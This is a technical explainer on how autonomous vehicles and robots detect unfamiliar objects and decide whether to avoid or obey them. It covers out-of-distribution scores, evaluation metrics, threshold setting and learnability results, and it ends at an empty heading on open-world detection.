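# How autonomous vehicles and robots detect novel objects and decide whether to avoid or obey them

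## Known objects, novel objects and the two ways to respond

Autonomous vehicles and mobile robots recognise objects with models trained on labelled examples, but no set of examples covers everything that can turn up on a road or in a corridor. A mattress may fall off a truck, or a road crew may set out barriers in a pattern that no recorded drive contains. The machine has to notice the unfamiliar object and work out how to move in response. The two basic responses are to keep clear of the object or to follow the instruction it carries.

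A traffic cone lying on its side in the middle of a lane has probably fallen off a truck, and a car should steer around it as it would around a cardboard box. When eight cones of the same make stand in a row from kerb to kerb, the road is closed, and the car should not look for a gap, even though a small car might just fit between two of them. A detector that recognises cones perfectly labels the objects "cone" in both cases, because only their arrangement differs.

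An *obstacle* is anything that the vehicle or robot should not hit or drive over, whatever its class. A *signal* is an object, person or arrangement of objects that conveys an instruction or warning. The two overlap, since a vehicle should obey a police officer directing traffic and also avoid hitting the officer. A vehicle or robot that recognises a signal should therefore heed it while still avoiding collisions.

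Traffic engineers distinguish traffic control devices from other objects by their purpose. FHWA's *Part 6 Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), the roadworks part of the US Federal Highway Administration's manual on signs and markings, defines a traffic control device as one whose main purpose is to communicate a rule, a warning or guidance to road users. Cones qualify, since the manual's *Chapter 6K. TTC Zone Channelizing Devices* lists them among the devices that warn road users of work and guide them past it, but a concrete barrier does not, because its main purpose is to stop vehicles physically. The manual also requires warning lights to flash on devices that stand alone or in a cluster. On a series of devices that guides traffic, the lights must burn steadily, because a row of flashing lights does not show drivers the path. Lights that flash in sequence along a merging lane are an exception.

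### The closed-set assumption

A closed-set classifier is a model that must assign every input to one of the classes in its training data. Its use rests on the closed-set assumption, also known as the closed-world assumption, which Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, write as

Y_tst ⊆ Y_tr

where Y_tr is the set of classes in the training data and Y_tst is the set of classes that appear in testing or use. On a packing line with six products that may well hold. On a public road it does not.

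In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) measured how models handle objects outside their known classes. They recorded 52 driving scenes with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and sorted the surroundings into 19 known classes, including one for traffic signs but none for traffic cones. In 33 of the scenes, there were also objects outside these classes, such as boxes, office chairs, ladders, shopping carts and metal barriers. The models had seen no examples of these objects labelled as unknown.

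The score was intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total extent they cover together. The best model averaged 41.0% over the known classes in the test scenes when it only had to label known things. When it also had to flag unknown ones, with the threshold set to catch 95% of them in a separate set of scenes, the average fell to 23.0%, because flagging a point as unknown by mistake removes it from its proper class. The score for the unknown objects was 1.1%. The test scenes are hard, some of them at night or in snow, and the same model reached only 58.4% on scenes without unknown objects. Still, a large part of the loss comes purely from having to flag unknown objects.

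*VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model can fail when it cannot label an object as unknown. It can ignore the region containing the object, absorb it into the background or force it into the nearest known class. If the model absorbs a mattress into the background, the rest of the system treats that area as drivable road. The model's confidence score may not reveal the error. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, notes that closed-set models can place unknown classes in a known category with high confidence.

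### What counts as novel

Novelty depends on the training data, so the same scene can be new to one system and routine for another. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point out that one earlier classification of difficult driving scenes counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, yet the hands-off driving systems that BMW and Daimler sell work only in traffic jams. Instead of listing examples, they would call an observation a corner case when its probability under the training data is close to zero.

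The clearest case is an object of a *new class*, such as an excavator when the model's list of classes doesn't include excavators. Researchers call this change in the set of labels semantic shift.

Objects in a known class can also have an *unusual appearance*. Fog or an overexposed camera changes how cars, people and signs look, but not what they are. This is covariate shift, a change in the inputs with no change in the labels. Whether an object is an unusual example of a known class or belongs to a new one depends partly on how narrowly the classes are defined. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, imagine a system that has learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens and then meets a tiger. The tiger could count as an unusual-looking animal or as the first example of a new class.

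Then there are known objects in an *unusual place or arrangement*. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) separates a contextual anomaly, such as a tree in the middle of the street, from a collective anomaly, which is a familiar thing in an unfamiliar quantity, such as the people in a demonstration. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, collect cases from Tesla cars on public roads: a truck carrying traffic lights that were not in operation, and billboards with a picture of a stop sign. They call these semantic anomalies, confusing combinations of things that are each perfectly familiar. (The name is unfortunate, since semantic *shift* means a new class.)

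This last kind is difficult for a detector of unfamiliar objects because the lights on the truck really are traffic lights. Elhafsi and colleagues point out that even a model with a perfect measure of its own uncertainty could report the stop sign on the billboard without flagging it as unusual. Schmidt and colleagues similarly argue that a strange location is not a corner case for a model that recognises the object equally well anywhere. There is also some disagreement over whether to call such cases novel. In 2021 Liu and colleagues called a familiar object in an improbable setting a surprise rather than a novelty, but in 2022 they called it contextual novelty, with a deer in a crowded city street as the example. The later usage is more useful for driving because it covers the row of cones, where every cone is familiar but the response still has to change.

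### From sensors to movement

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Cameras, lidar and radar supply the raw readings. Perception software turns these into objects and surfaces with positions, prediction software estimates where the moving ones will be over the next few seconds, and planning software then chooses a path and a speed. Some developers train one large network to do most of this, but the network must still solve the same problems. The planner must account for whether the car may enter a region and how bad a collision there would be. Engineers have normally worked this out in advance for cars and pedestrians, but usually not for a mattress. This is why Zhang and colleagues argue that neither the name "mattress" nor the label "unknown" is enough to plan with.

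Maps add what sensors cannot easily see, such as which lanes connect and where the permanent signs and lights stand. A traffic light being carried on a truck is not on the map, and software can use that as a clue that the light does not control traffic. But a crew that closed a lane this morning is also missing from the map unless someone has updated it. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is approved to drive. It limits how many surprises the vehicle meets, but objects such as mattresses can still turn up on the road within it. Schmidt and colleagues note that existing systems need quite specific weather, road types and mapped areas to work reliably.

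### Four outcomes

Suppose the system has noticed the object. What it is and how the vehicle treats it then give four combinations.

| What the object is | Vehicle treats it as an obstacle | Vehicle treats it as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Obstacle only** (a fallen cone) | Correct: it steers around the cone or stops short of it | Error: it follows an instruction that nobody gave, typically by stopping in moving traffic, where another vehicle may hit it |
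| **Signal** (a row of cones across the road) | Error: it avoids touching the cones and drives past or between them, towards workers, an open trench or oncoming traffic | Correct: it takes the marked route, or waits |

Experiments by Elhafsi and colleagues show the first error. They built a driving program in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a rule-based planner that followed a route and obeyed stop signs and traffic lights. Object-detection software looked for extra signs and lights in the camera image. When it detected a stop sign, the car halted at the nearest point on its route. When it detected a traffic light, the program masked the red, yellow and green pixels and followed whichever colour was most prominent. The researchers then placed billboards or posters showing stop signs along the route in 16 scenarios, and a truck carrying a traffic light in another 18. The car stopped in unsafe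 places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. This shows that a correct detection can lead to a dangerous stop, but it is weak evidence of how often a commercial vehicle would make the same mistake, because a planner this simple obeys whatever the detector reports.

With the opposite error, collision avoidance can work flawlessly and still not keep the vehicle out of a place it should not be. In 2026, some Waymo robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. People inside such a zone are badly placed to cope with a vehicle that enters by mistake, and FHWA's manual stresses how exposed workers already are to drivers who do not expect the changed layout.

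Which error is worse depends on the situation. A needless stop delays the vehicle by a few seconds on an empty side street, but it can cause a fatal crash on a fast road at night. A blanket rule such as "when unsure, obey" or "when unsure, go around" is therefore hard to defend.

### Pairing a description with a response

Bing Liu and colleagues describe in general terms how an agent gets from noticing something to acting on it, first in the 2021 paper and more fully in 2022. Their agent has a main task, such as driving or greeting hotel guests, and learns while doing it.

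1. It detects that something is novel.
2. It checks whether the novelty matters to the task. A strange object in a shop window does not matter to a car.
3. It *characterises* the novelty, which means describing it in terms of what the agent already knows.
4. It chooses a response to fit the description, after weighing the risk of being wrong.

Liu and colleagues write the result as a pair, (c, r), where c is the characterisation and r is the response. In their hotel example, a robot at the door meets someone it has never seen. If it characterises the newcomer as a "person with luggage", it welcomes the guest and asks for a name. If the characterisation is "person without luggage", it does nothing, and if the newcomer looks like an animal, it notifies a member of staff. For a car, the useful characterisations are whether the object is moving, in which direction and how fast. If the novel object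 is mobile, the car may wait for it to leave the road. If it looks like a dog, the car may react as it would to a dog. If no characterisation is possible, the car uses its default response, which is to slow down or stop.

The relevance check is more important than it may seem, because an agent without it can waste most of its effort on new objects that don't affect its task. Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) built the *NovelCraft* test set from a version of the video game Minecraft in which a software agent gathers materials to make a pogo stick. They added 51 kinds of object that neither helped nor hindered the agent, and two changes that did matter: fences that blocked access to the trees, and a new kind of tree that gave wood more efficiently.

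Liu and colleagues propose describing a new object only by the handful of properties a machine needs to choose its response. They work backwards from the possible responses, which are few. For a car, they list slowing down, stopping and swerving. A car that knows an object is solid and stationary doesn't need to know what it is called. This is a good argument for obstacles but a weaker one for signals, because every response on the list is a way to avoid hitting something. Obeying a signal can mean following a detour or crossing a solid line when an officer waves the car across, and the car can't choose between such responses from size and speed alone.

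Liu and colleagues also openly assume that the agent already knows enough about the world to describe the new thing, and in 2021 they warned that a system might need a large number of separate classifiers for this. The working system they describe in both papers, a text interface called CML that learns new wordings of commands, also has a much easier task than a car does. When CML can't interpret "turn off the light in the kitchen", it shows the user a short list of likely meanings to choose from. A car approaching a row of cones at 40 mph has less time, and there may be nobody on board to ask.

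Since then, vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, have become an obvious source of the missing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues used the internal image features of one, Qwen3.5, to describe every pixel of a scene by how it should affect driving. A seven-rank scale for *drivability* runs from the car's own lane to places it cannot go, and a five-rank scale for *vulnerability* runs from nothing to collide with to unprotected people and animals. They trained the system in simulation and tested it on objects that were not in the simulated training data. In real photographs, it correctly gave the highest vulnerability rank to 77.5% of the pixels that belonged in that rank, compared with 69.6% for the best of four models without a VLM. In simulated scenes, the figures were 54.9% and 48.1%.

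All five models, with or without the VLM, marked between 97.8% and 99.4% of the new objects' pixels as not drivable in both tests. At least with this training, the models easily recognised that a strange object was in the way but still struggled to recognise what kind of object it was. The tests scored only the pixels of the strange objects, so they do not measure how often the models raised false alarms, and no planner has yet used these outputs to drive.

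A model with general knowledge can also overlook what matters in a scene. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports failures of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Given a stop sign on a billboard, GPT-4o classed the scene as normal and described the sign as an important safety reminder. That description was reasonable, but it left out the one fact a planner needed, that a car might stop for the sign. For one truck carrying a traffic light, GPT-4o did report an anomaly, but the reason it gave was that the vehicle was out of line. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model fails.

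Zhang and colleagues' scales have a similar gap. Only one of the twelve ranks, the drivability rank for road that a red light currently blocks, refers to a temporary instruction. No rank covers road that a row of cones has closed.

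## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is and setting the alarm

Before a vehicle or robot can describe a novel object or choose a response to it, it has to notice that the object is novel. Most detectors do this with an *unfamiliarity score*, a single number for each input, and a threshold. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, write the rule the other way up, with an acceptance score S(x) that is high for familiar inputs:

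- if S(x) ≥ δ, give x the label of its most likely known class
- if S(x) < δ, call x unknown

Here δ is the threshold. Reversing the sign of S gives an equivalent unfamiliarity score. The same scores work for a whole image, one object in it or, in many camera detectors, a single pixel.

### Open-space risk

A classifier divides up all possible inputs, including those that resemble nothing in its training data. If it separates cars from pedestrians with a straight boundary, everything on the car side counts as a car, however far it lies from any real one. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Walter Scheirer and colleagues called the territory far from all training examples *open space*, and they measured how much of it a classifier claims:

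R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

f(x) equals 1 where the classifier accepts x as a member of a known class and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, and S is a ball large enough to hold the class's training examples and the accepted part of the open space. The *open-space risk* R_O is therefore the share of the accepted space that no training example supports. If the known cars fill 1 unit of a 100-unit area and the classifier labels 50 units "car", including that one, then 49 of the 50 accepted units are open space and the risk is 0.98.

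A classifier could eliminate open-space risk by accepting only inputs very close to a training example, but it would reject any car with an unusual shape. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise open-space risk and ordinary training error together. The formula for open-space risk measures volume, so it doesn't account for where novel objects are likely to appear.

### From logits to a score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per known class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

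p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The *maximum softmax probability* is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, and a low value is treated as a sign of an unknown object. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, and it has proved hard to outperform.

The *energy* score uses the same logits but skips the division:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

High energy means the input is unfamiliar. Suppose a model with three classes (car, pedestrian and cyclist) outputs logits of 6, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. The top probability is 403.4 / 407.1 = 0.99, and the energy is −log 407.1 = −6.01.

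| Logits | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0) | 0.99 | −6.01 |
| (2, 1.8, 1.7) | 0.39 | −2.94 |
| (12, 11, 10) | 0.67 | −12.41 |

The second input is less familiar than the first by both top probability and energy. The third is less familiar than the first by top probability, but the most familiar of all by energy. With thresholds of 0.8 for top probability and −5 for energy, the third input would raise an alarm only under top probability.

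This is because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall size. Logits of (2, 1, 0) also give a top probability of 0.67, but their energy is −2.41, which makes them the most unfamiliar input so far. Logit size carries some information, since *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that images of known classes tend to produce larger internal features than images of unknown ones.

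If a novel object, such as a mattress, happens to produce the logits (6, 1, 0), the system will accept it as a car under either score.

The *Mahalanobis distance* works one layer earlier, on the list of feature values from which the model computes its logits:

1. Run the training images through the model and record the feature vector of each.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get its centre μ_c.
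3. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the features normally spread in each direction around their centres.
4. For a new input with features e(x), find the distance to the nearest centre:

D(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Unlike straight-line distance, this measure divides by the normal spread. If one feature has a variance of 4 and another a variance of 0.25, a deviation of 2 units adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance for the first feature and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second.

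All three scores take the trained model as it is. *Outlier exposure* changes the training itself, by adding sample images of things outside the known classes and teaching the model to be undecided about them. The loss that training minimises is

L = (average error on known images) + α · (average error on sample outliers)

Both errors are cross-entropies, which penalise a model for giving low probability to the right answer. The right answer is the image's class for a known image and an equal split between all K classes for an outlier. With three classes, the outlier error can't fall below log 3 = 1.10. An outlier that produces logits of (2, 1.8, 1.7) has an error of 1.11, close to the minimum, while one that produces (6, 1, 0) has an error of 3.68. Training therefore makes the model less confident on the sample outliers, in the hope that it will also be less confident on other kinds.

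### Grading a detector

AUROC is the probability that a random unknown input scores as more unfamiliar than a random known one, with ties counting as half. Assigning scores at random would give 0.5 on average. Suppose four known objects have unfamiliarity scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two unknown ones have scores of 4 and 9. The unknown object scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of one known and one unknown object, so the AUROC is 7/8 = 0.875.

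FPR95 is the percentage of known inputs that are wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown ones. In the example, catching 95% of the two unknown objects means catching both, so the threshold has to be 4 or lower. The known object with a score of 6 then sets off the alarm too, so the FPR95 is 25%.

Papers often use the name FPR95 for a different error. Yang and colleagues describe a convention that treats normal inputs as positives and anomalies as negatives. Under this convention, the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, and the false positives are the unknown inputs it also accepts. FPR95 is then the miss rate at 5% false alarms, which differs from the false alarm rate at 5% misses.

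### Do the scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment to these scores will make them reliable. A detector needs to determine whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Softmax and energy scores instead measure how sure the model is about which known class to choose, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's features are from those of the training images. Both are proxies, and they fail when low confidence or a large distance doesn't coincide with a different source.

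In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier only on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. Ears, fur and four legs are enough to separate a cat from a truck, so the model did not have to learn what separates a cat from a dog, and its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. In a similar test, a model trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

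These are toy models, and dogs are a hard test for a network trained on cats because the two look alike. Li and colleagues therefore also tested four networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The unknown images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects from classes outside the thousand), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals).

For each combination, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given labelled features of both known and unknown images, an advantage no real detector has. Even so, the oracle could not cleanly separate the known images from the harder unknown ones. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features. However, a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot, so the oracle gives a good estimate of the best possible performance rather than a proven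 limit.

In a second version of the experiment, Li and colleagues measured how much a detector loses by not knowing which features to use. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of vectors varies, to the known and unknown features together. They kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions that helped with one set of unknown images hurt with others. With one network, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A designer who doesn't know what will turn up on the road therefore can't choose the right directions in advance.

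The softmax-type scores had their own failures. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct. The networks gave low confidence to these photographs even though they came from the training source, and the AUROC for telling them from ImageNet-OOD images was only about 0.6. A street scene with a cyclist in front of a parked car can be ambiguous in the same way. Conversely, the networks gave such high confidence to unfamiliar pictures of striped surfaces that every softmax-type score did about as well as chance. Across 14 networks and the three collections, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 66.5% of unknown ones. With energy and two related scores, more than 60% of unknown images were accepted.

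Li and colleagues then go through the usual remedies:

- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods** look for disagreement between several plausible versions of the model. More training data leaves fewer plausible versions, so they come to agree about unknown objects too. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the data grew and approached the level of a single ordinary model.
- **An extra "unknown" class** needs examples. A network that knew keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its sample unknowns, recognised bottles and cans as unknown. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
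- **Outlier exposure** made a network better at spotting most new classes. It also cut the network's accuracy by over 10% on known objects in altered images, which is a poor trade for a car that has to recognise pedestrians in fog.
- **Generative models** estimate how probable an input is under the training data, which sounds like the right question. But a detector needs to compare that probability with how probable the input is under some *other* source.

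In a one-dimensional example of the last problem, known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known data assigns −2 and +2 the same low probability, though −2 almost certainly comes from the known source. Scoring by that model gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the known data terribly, but it then ranks every input from left to right, which raises the AUROC to 0.92, the best possible.

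*Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm of Representation* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2022), which predates the critique, offers an explanation for why the scores work as often as they do. Training pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. As a result, changes in the image barely alter the features within a known class but alter them quickly between classes. An unknown object is likely to fall in one of these fast-changing regions, which distinguishes it from known objects even though the model was never trained on anything like it.

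The argument depends on assumptions about how training behaves, and it makes separation likely but not certain. It fits the findings of Li and colleagues quite well. The dogs fell in the region where cats belong, which training had smoothed over.

### From small tests to large ones

Researchers had developed these methods mostly on tiny images with ten or a hundred classes. In 2019, Roady and colleagues compared them on ImageNet and on a collection of 434 kinds of places. Training designed to separate known from unknown classes helped much less at that scale. Training against background examples could help, but with a thousand known classes it was hard to find images that contained none of those classes. ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters each image before scoring it, was the most successful method. It needs three passes through the network instead of one, which is a real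 drawback on a moving vehicle.

The large comparison by Wang and colleagues shows the same gap. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC over six collections of unknown images from 0.934 with ordinary training to 0.986, both scored by maximum softmax probability. Outlier exposure did worse than ordinary training on eight tests that used larger networks and unknown classes resembling the known ones, such as unfamiliar species of bird. Ordinary training averaged 0.841 on these tests, while outlier exposure averaged 0.810 when the sample outliers were photographs of places and 0.742 when they were general photographs from the web.

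Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier success to sample outliers that closely resembled the unknown images in the small tests. The resemblance was weaker when they measured features at the larger scale. The place photographs did help slightly on the ImageNet tests, but the result still suggests that outlier exposure mostly teaches a model about the outliers in its sample. A developer who trains a model on mattresses and ladders can expect it to detect those objects better, and perhaps similar ones such as planks.

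The choice of score mattered less than the small tests had suggested. Wang and colleagues recommend scores that respond to the size of the features, such as energy and the largest raw logit. But for new classes at the larger scale, energy, the largest logit and maximum softmax probability all averaged 0.807 across four tests. The recommended scores did better only for known classes in altered images.

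Foundation models, which learn general features from very large collections of images, do better. Li and colleagues tested the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, and versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions. Bigger models with more varied training separated known from unknown images more easily, and Li and colleagues recommend such training to anyone who has to use these scores. But even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD stayed above 5%, and the best practical score did much worse than the oracle.

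Such gains are harder to interpret because some networks had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet that contains the test's "unknown" classes, and their detection scores jumped. An object can thus be absent from a car's list of classes but present in the training data of the model that supplies the car's features. This helps developers, because the features can distinguish a mattress from a car even if no one defined a mattress class. But a benchmark made of common objects will overstate how well the car handles something that is new to everyone.

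### Where to put the threshold

Developers usually have plenty of data on known objects and few real unknowns, so they commonly set the alarm threshold using only the known data. They score examples held out of training and set the threshold so that only the target share of them score above it. With 2,000 held-out objects and a target of 2%, the 40 highest scores would set off the alarm. This controls false alarms on similar data but doesn't measure how many unknown objects the system will catch. The threshold also goes out of date when conditions change, because fog, for example, can raise the scores of ordinary cars.

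Setting the threshold by detection rate requires a sample of unknown objects, and the rate holds only for unknowns like those in the sample. Yan and colleagues set theirs this way for their driving scenes and lost accuracy on known classes, as described earlier. Some methods set a separate threshold for each class, which makes sense when some classes vary more than others. Cyclists vary more in shape than stop signs, for example, so a shared threshold can flag too many cyclists as unknown and miss too many unknown objects mistaken for stop signs.

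Either method is harder to use because novel objects are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unknown objects and wrongly flags 2% of known ones. Its AUROC is then at least 0.93, and its FPR95 is 2%, far better than most of the results above. If one object in 10,000 is unknown, the detector still raises about 200 false alarms for every unknown object it encounters.

| Per 10,000 objects | Number | Expected alarms |
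|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 1 | 0.95 |
| Known | 9,999 | 200 |

Fewer than 1 in 200 alarms are real (0.95 of about 201). For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01%.

AUROC and FPR95 do not reveal this problem because they are calculated from separate rates for known and unknown objects, regardless of how common each is. Average precision changes with the rarity of unknown objects, so it gives a better picture if the test includes a realistic share of them, but few tests do.

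A detector can be useful even if few of its alarms are real. This one is worth having if missing an unknown object does more than about 210 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm, because slowing slightly does far less harm than braking hard in traffic. Two thresholds may therefore be better than one. The lower could trigger a closer look, and the higher could trigger any response that passengers would feel.

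### Looking again over several frames

A car sees most objects more than once. Suppose the detector scores each object in five video frames and raises an alarm only if at least three of the five scores cross the threshold. If errors in different frames were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 2% to 0.008%, and the detection rate would rise from 95% to 99.9%. Per 10,000 objects, the detector would raise about one real alarm and 0.8 false ones, so more than half of its alarms would be real.

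But errors in successive frames are not independent, because the frames show the same object to the same model, usually from nearly the same angle and in the same light. Li and colleagues found systematic failures. The networks assigned high confidence to striped surfaces as a group, and the dogs looked like cats in general, so a second photograph of the same dog would probably not have helped.

Suppose half of the false alarms come from known objects that score as unfamiliar in every frame, such as a car with an unusual trailer. These make up 1% of known objects, or about 100 in 10,000. The three-out-of-five rule removes nearly all the other false alarms but none of these, so about 1 alarm in 100 is real, instead of more than half. The rule also misses any unknown object that the model misclassifies as a car in every frame.

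Tracking helps most when the later views are really different, for example because the car is closer and the object fills more of the image, or because another sensor has measured it. But tracking an object for five frames at ten frames a second takes about half a second, and a car at 65 mph covers nearly 15 metres in that time.

### A guarantee, and its price

None of these recipes guarantees a detection rate for real unknown objects. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Si Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to do so. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a small error.

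Their method needs two sets of data. One is clean and holds only known classes. The other is an unlabelled mixture, of which a fraction α is unknown. Nobody has to say which items these are, but someone has to know α. For any threshold u, let F₀(u) be the share of known items that score below it, F_a(u) the share of unknown items and F_m(u) the share of the mixture. Then

F_m(u) = (1 − α) F₀(u) + α F_a(u)

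and so

F_a(u) = [F_m(u) − (1 − α) F₀(u)] / α

The developer can measure everything on the right-hand side. Suppose α is 0.1 and, at some threshold, 99% of the clean set and 90% of the mixture score below it. Then F_a = (0.90 − 0.9 × 0.99) / 0.1 = 0.09, so 9% of the unknown items score below the threshold and are missed. The developer can calculate this without labelling any unknown items. If 9% is too many, the developer lowers the threshold.

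With limited data these shares are only estimates. Liu and colleagues proved that if the method aims to miss a share q, then with probability at least 1 − δ it will miss no more than q + ε, provided that each set holds more than

n = ½ · ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

items. (Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, not a threshold.) The last factor is the expensive one. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula asks for about 315,000 items per set when one item in ten is unknown. When one in 10,000 is unknown, it asks for 350 billion.

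The formula tends to overestimate how many items are needed. In one of the paper's simulations, with a tenth of the data unknown, it gave a figure about 86 times the number the experiment had used to reach the same detection rate. Dividing the formula's figure by 100 would still leave the rare case needing 3.5 billion items.

A developer could get around this by enriching the mixture with novel objects. The guarantee still holds if novel objects are rarer on the road than in the mixture, so a fleet could collect clips in which one object in ten is novel and calibrate on those. But the guarantee depends on the assumption that future novel objects come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. That is plausible for the survey of freshwater insects Liu and colleagues had in mind. On a road, the assumption fails as soon as a new type of delivery robot appears, and Liu and colleagues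 rule out settings where an adversary chooses the unknown inputs.

The guarantee also covers only the detection rate. It holds even with a poor score, but a poor score produces more false alarms. On six standard datasets, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, and it was higher on images. If the developer knows only an upper limit for α, the guarantee still holds under a mild condition on the score, but overestimating α leads to more false alarms. Raising the assumed α by 0.002 to 0.01 increased the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points.

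### What can be learned from known data alone

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, no algorithm can do without the mixture and learn to detect every kind of unknown from known data. They call detection *learnable* over a set of possible situations if some algorithm, given only known examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available classifier as the number of examples grows. The algorithm must do so in every situation in the set, at a rate they all share.

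They weigh the two kinds of error by the fraction α of inputs that are unknown:

R^α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

R_in is the error of classifier h on known inputs and R_out its error on unknown ones. When α can take any value, learning requires what they call the linear condition:

min R^α = (1 − α) · min R_in + α · min R_out

(The exact statement uses the infimum, the lowest value that classifiers can approach.) The condition requires that minimizing error on known inputs not conflict with minimizing error on unknown ones. Suppose there is only one known class and some unknown inputs look exactly like known ones. Accepting everything gives no error on the known inputs, and rejecting everything gives no error on the unknown ones, so the right-hand side is zero. But no single classifier can both accept and reject the inputs that look alike, so the left-hand side is above zero and the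 condition fails. Therefore, no algorithm can learn detection across all possible situations.

Detecting unknown inputs can be impossible to learn even when they don't overlap with known ones. Fang and colleagues proved this in a second impossibility result, which covers families of classifiers that have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension, in learning theory) and can accept infinitely many inputs. In ordinary classification, limited flexibility guarantees that a classifier can be learned from enough data. For the usual fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for this to help in practice.

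A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so they do not depend on choosing a threshold. Both papers also show that detection can be learnable when unknown images clearly differ from known ones in content and style, or when the set of possible known distributions is finite and a condition similar to the linear one holds. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detector will work everywhere and that different uses need different ones.

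Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may vary from one situation to another. Even then, detection is impossible if the only assumption is that known and unknown inputs do not overlap, because infinitely many arrangements of the two fit any finite set of examples. It becomes possible if a gap wider than some fixed distance τ separates them. If the known inputs also fit within a region of limited size, one fixed amount of data is enough for every situation.

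The algorithm for this case accepts an input only if no arrangement consistent with the examples could make it unknown. Here, that means accepting everything within τ of a training example and rejecting the rest. This is similar to distance scores such as Mahalanobis, which also assume that the features place unknown objects far from known ones. That assumption failed in the model trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, where the features for dogs overlapped with those for cats and nothing in the training had pushed them apart.

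## Finding unknown objects in camera images

The scores described so far apply to an input that someone has already picked out, such as a photograph of a dog. A car's camera captures a whole street, so the software has to find the object first. Ordinary training makes this harder because it teaches a detector to ignore anything without a label.

An object detector proposes many boxes in an image, then gives each box a class or discards it as background. It learns from images in which people have drawn boxes only around objects of the known classes. If a training image shows a car beside a mattress, only the car has a label. Training then treats a box around the mattress as a mistake, just like a box around bare asphalt.

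A classifier that receives a cropped object only has to decide whether the object is known or unknown. A detector also has to rule out background, which includes boxes that hold half an object or two objects. Ye, Xi and Luo (2026) note in *OW-DAR* that unknown objects resembling a known class tend to be labeled as that class, while the detector discards other unknown objects as background. In one of their examples, an early detector missed a skateboard in plain view because the skateboard looked nothing like the known classes.

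### Open-world detection

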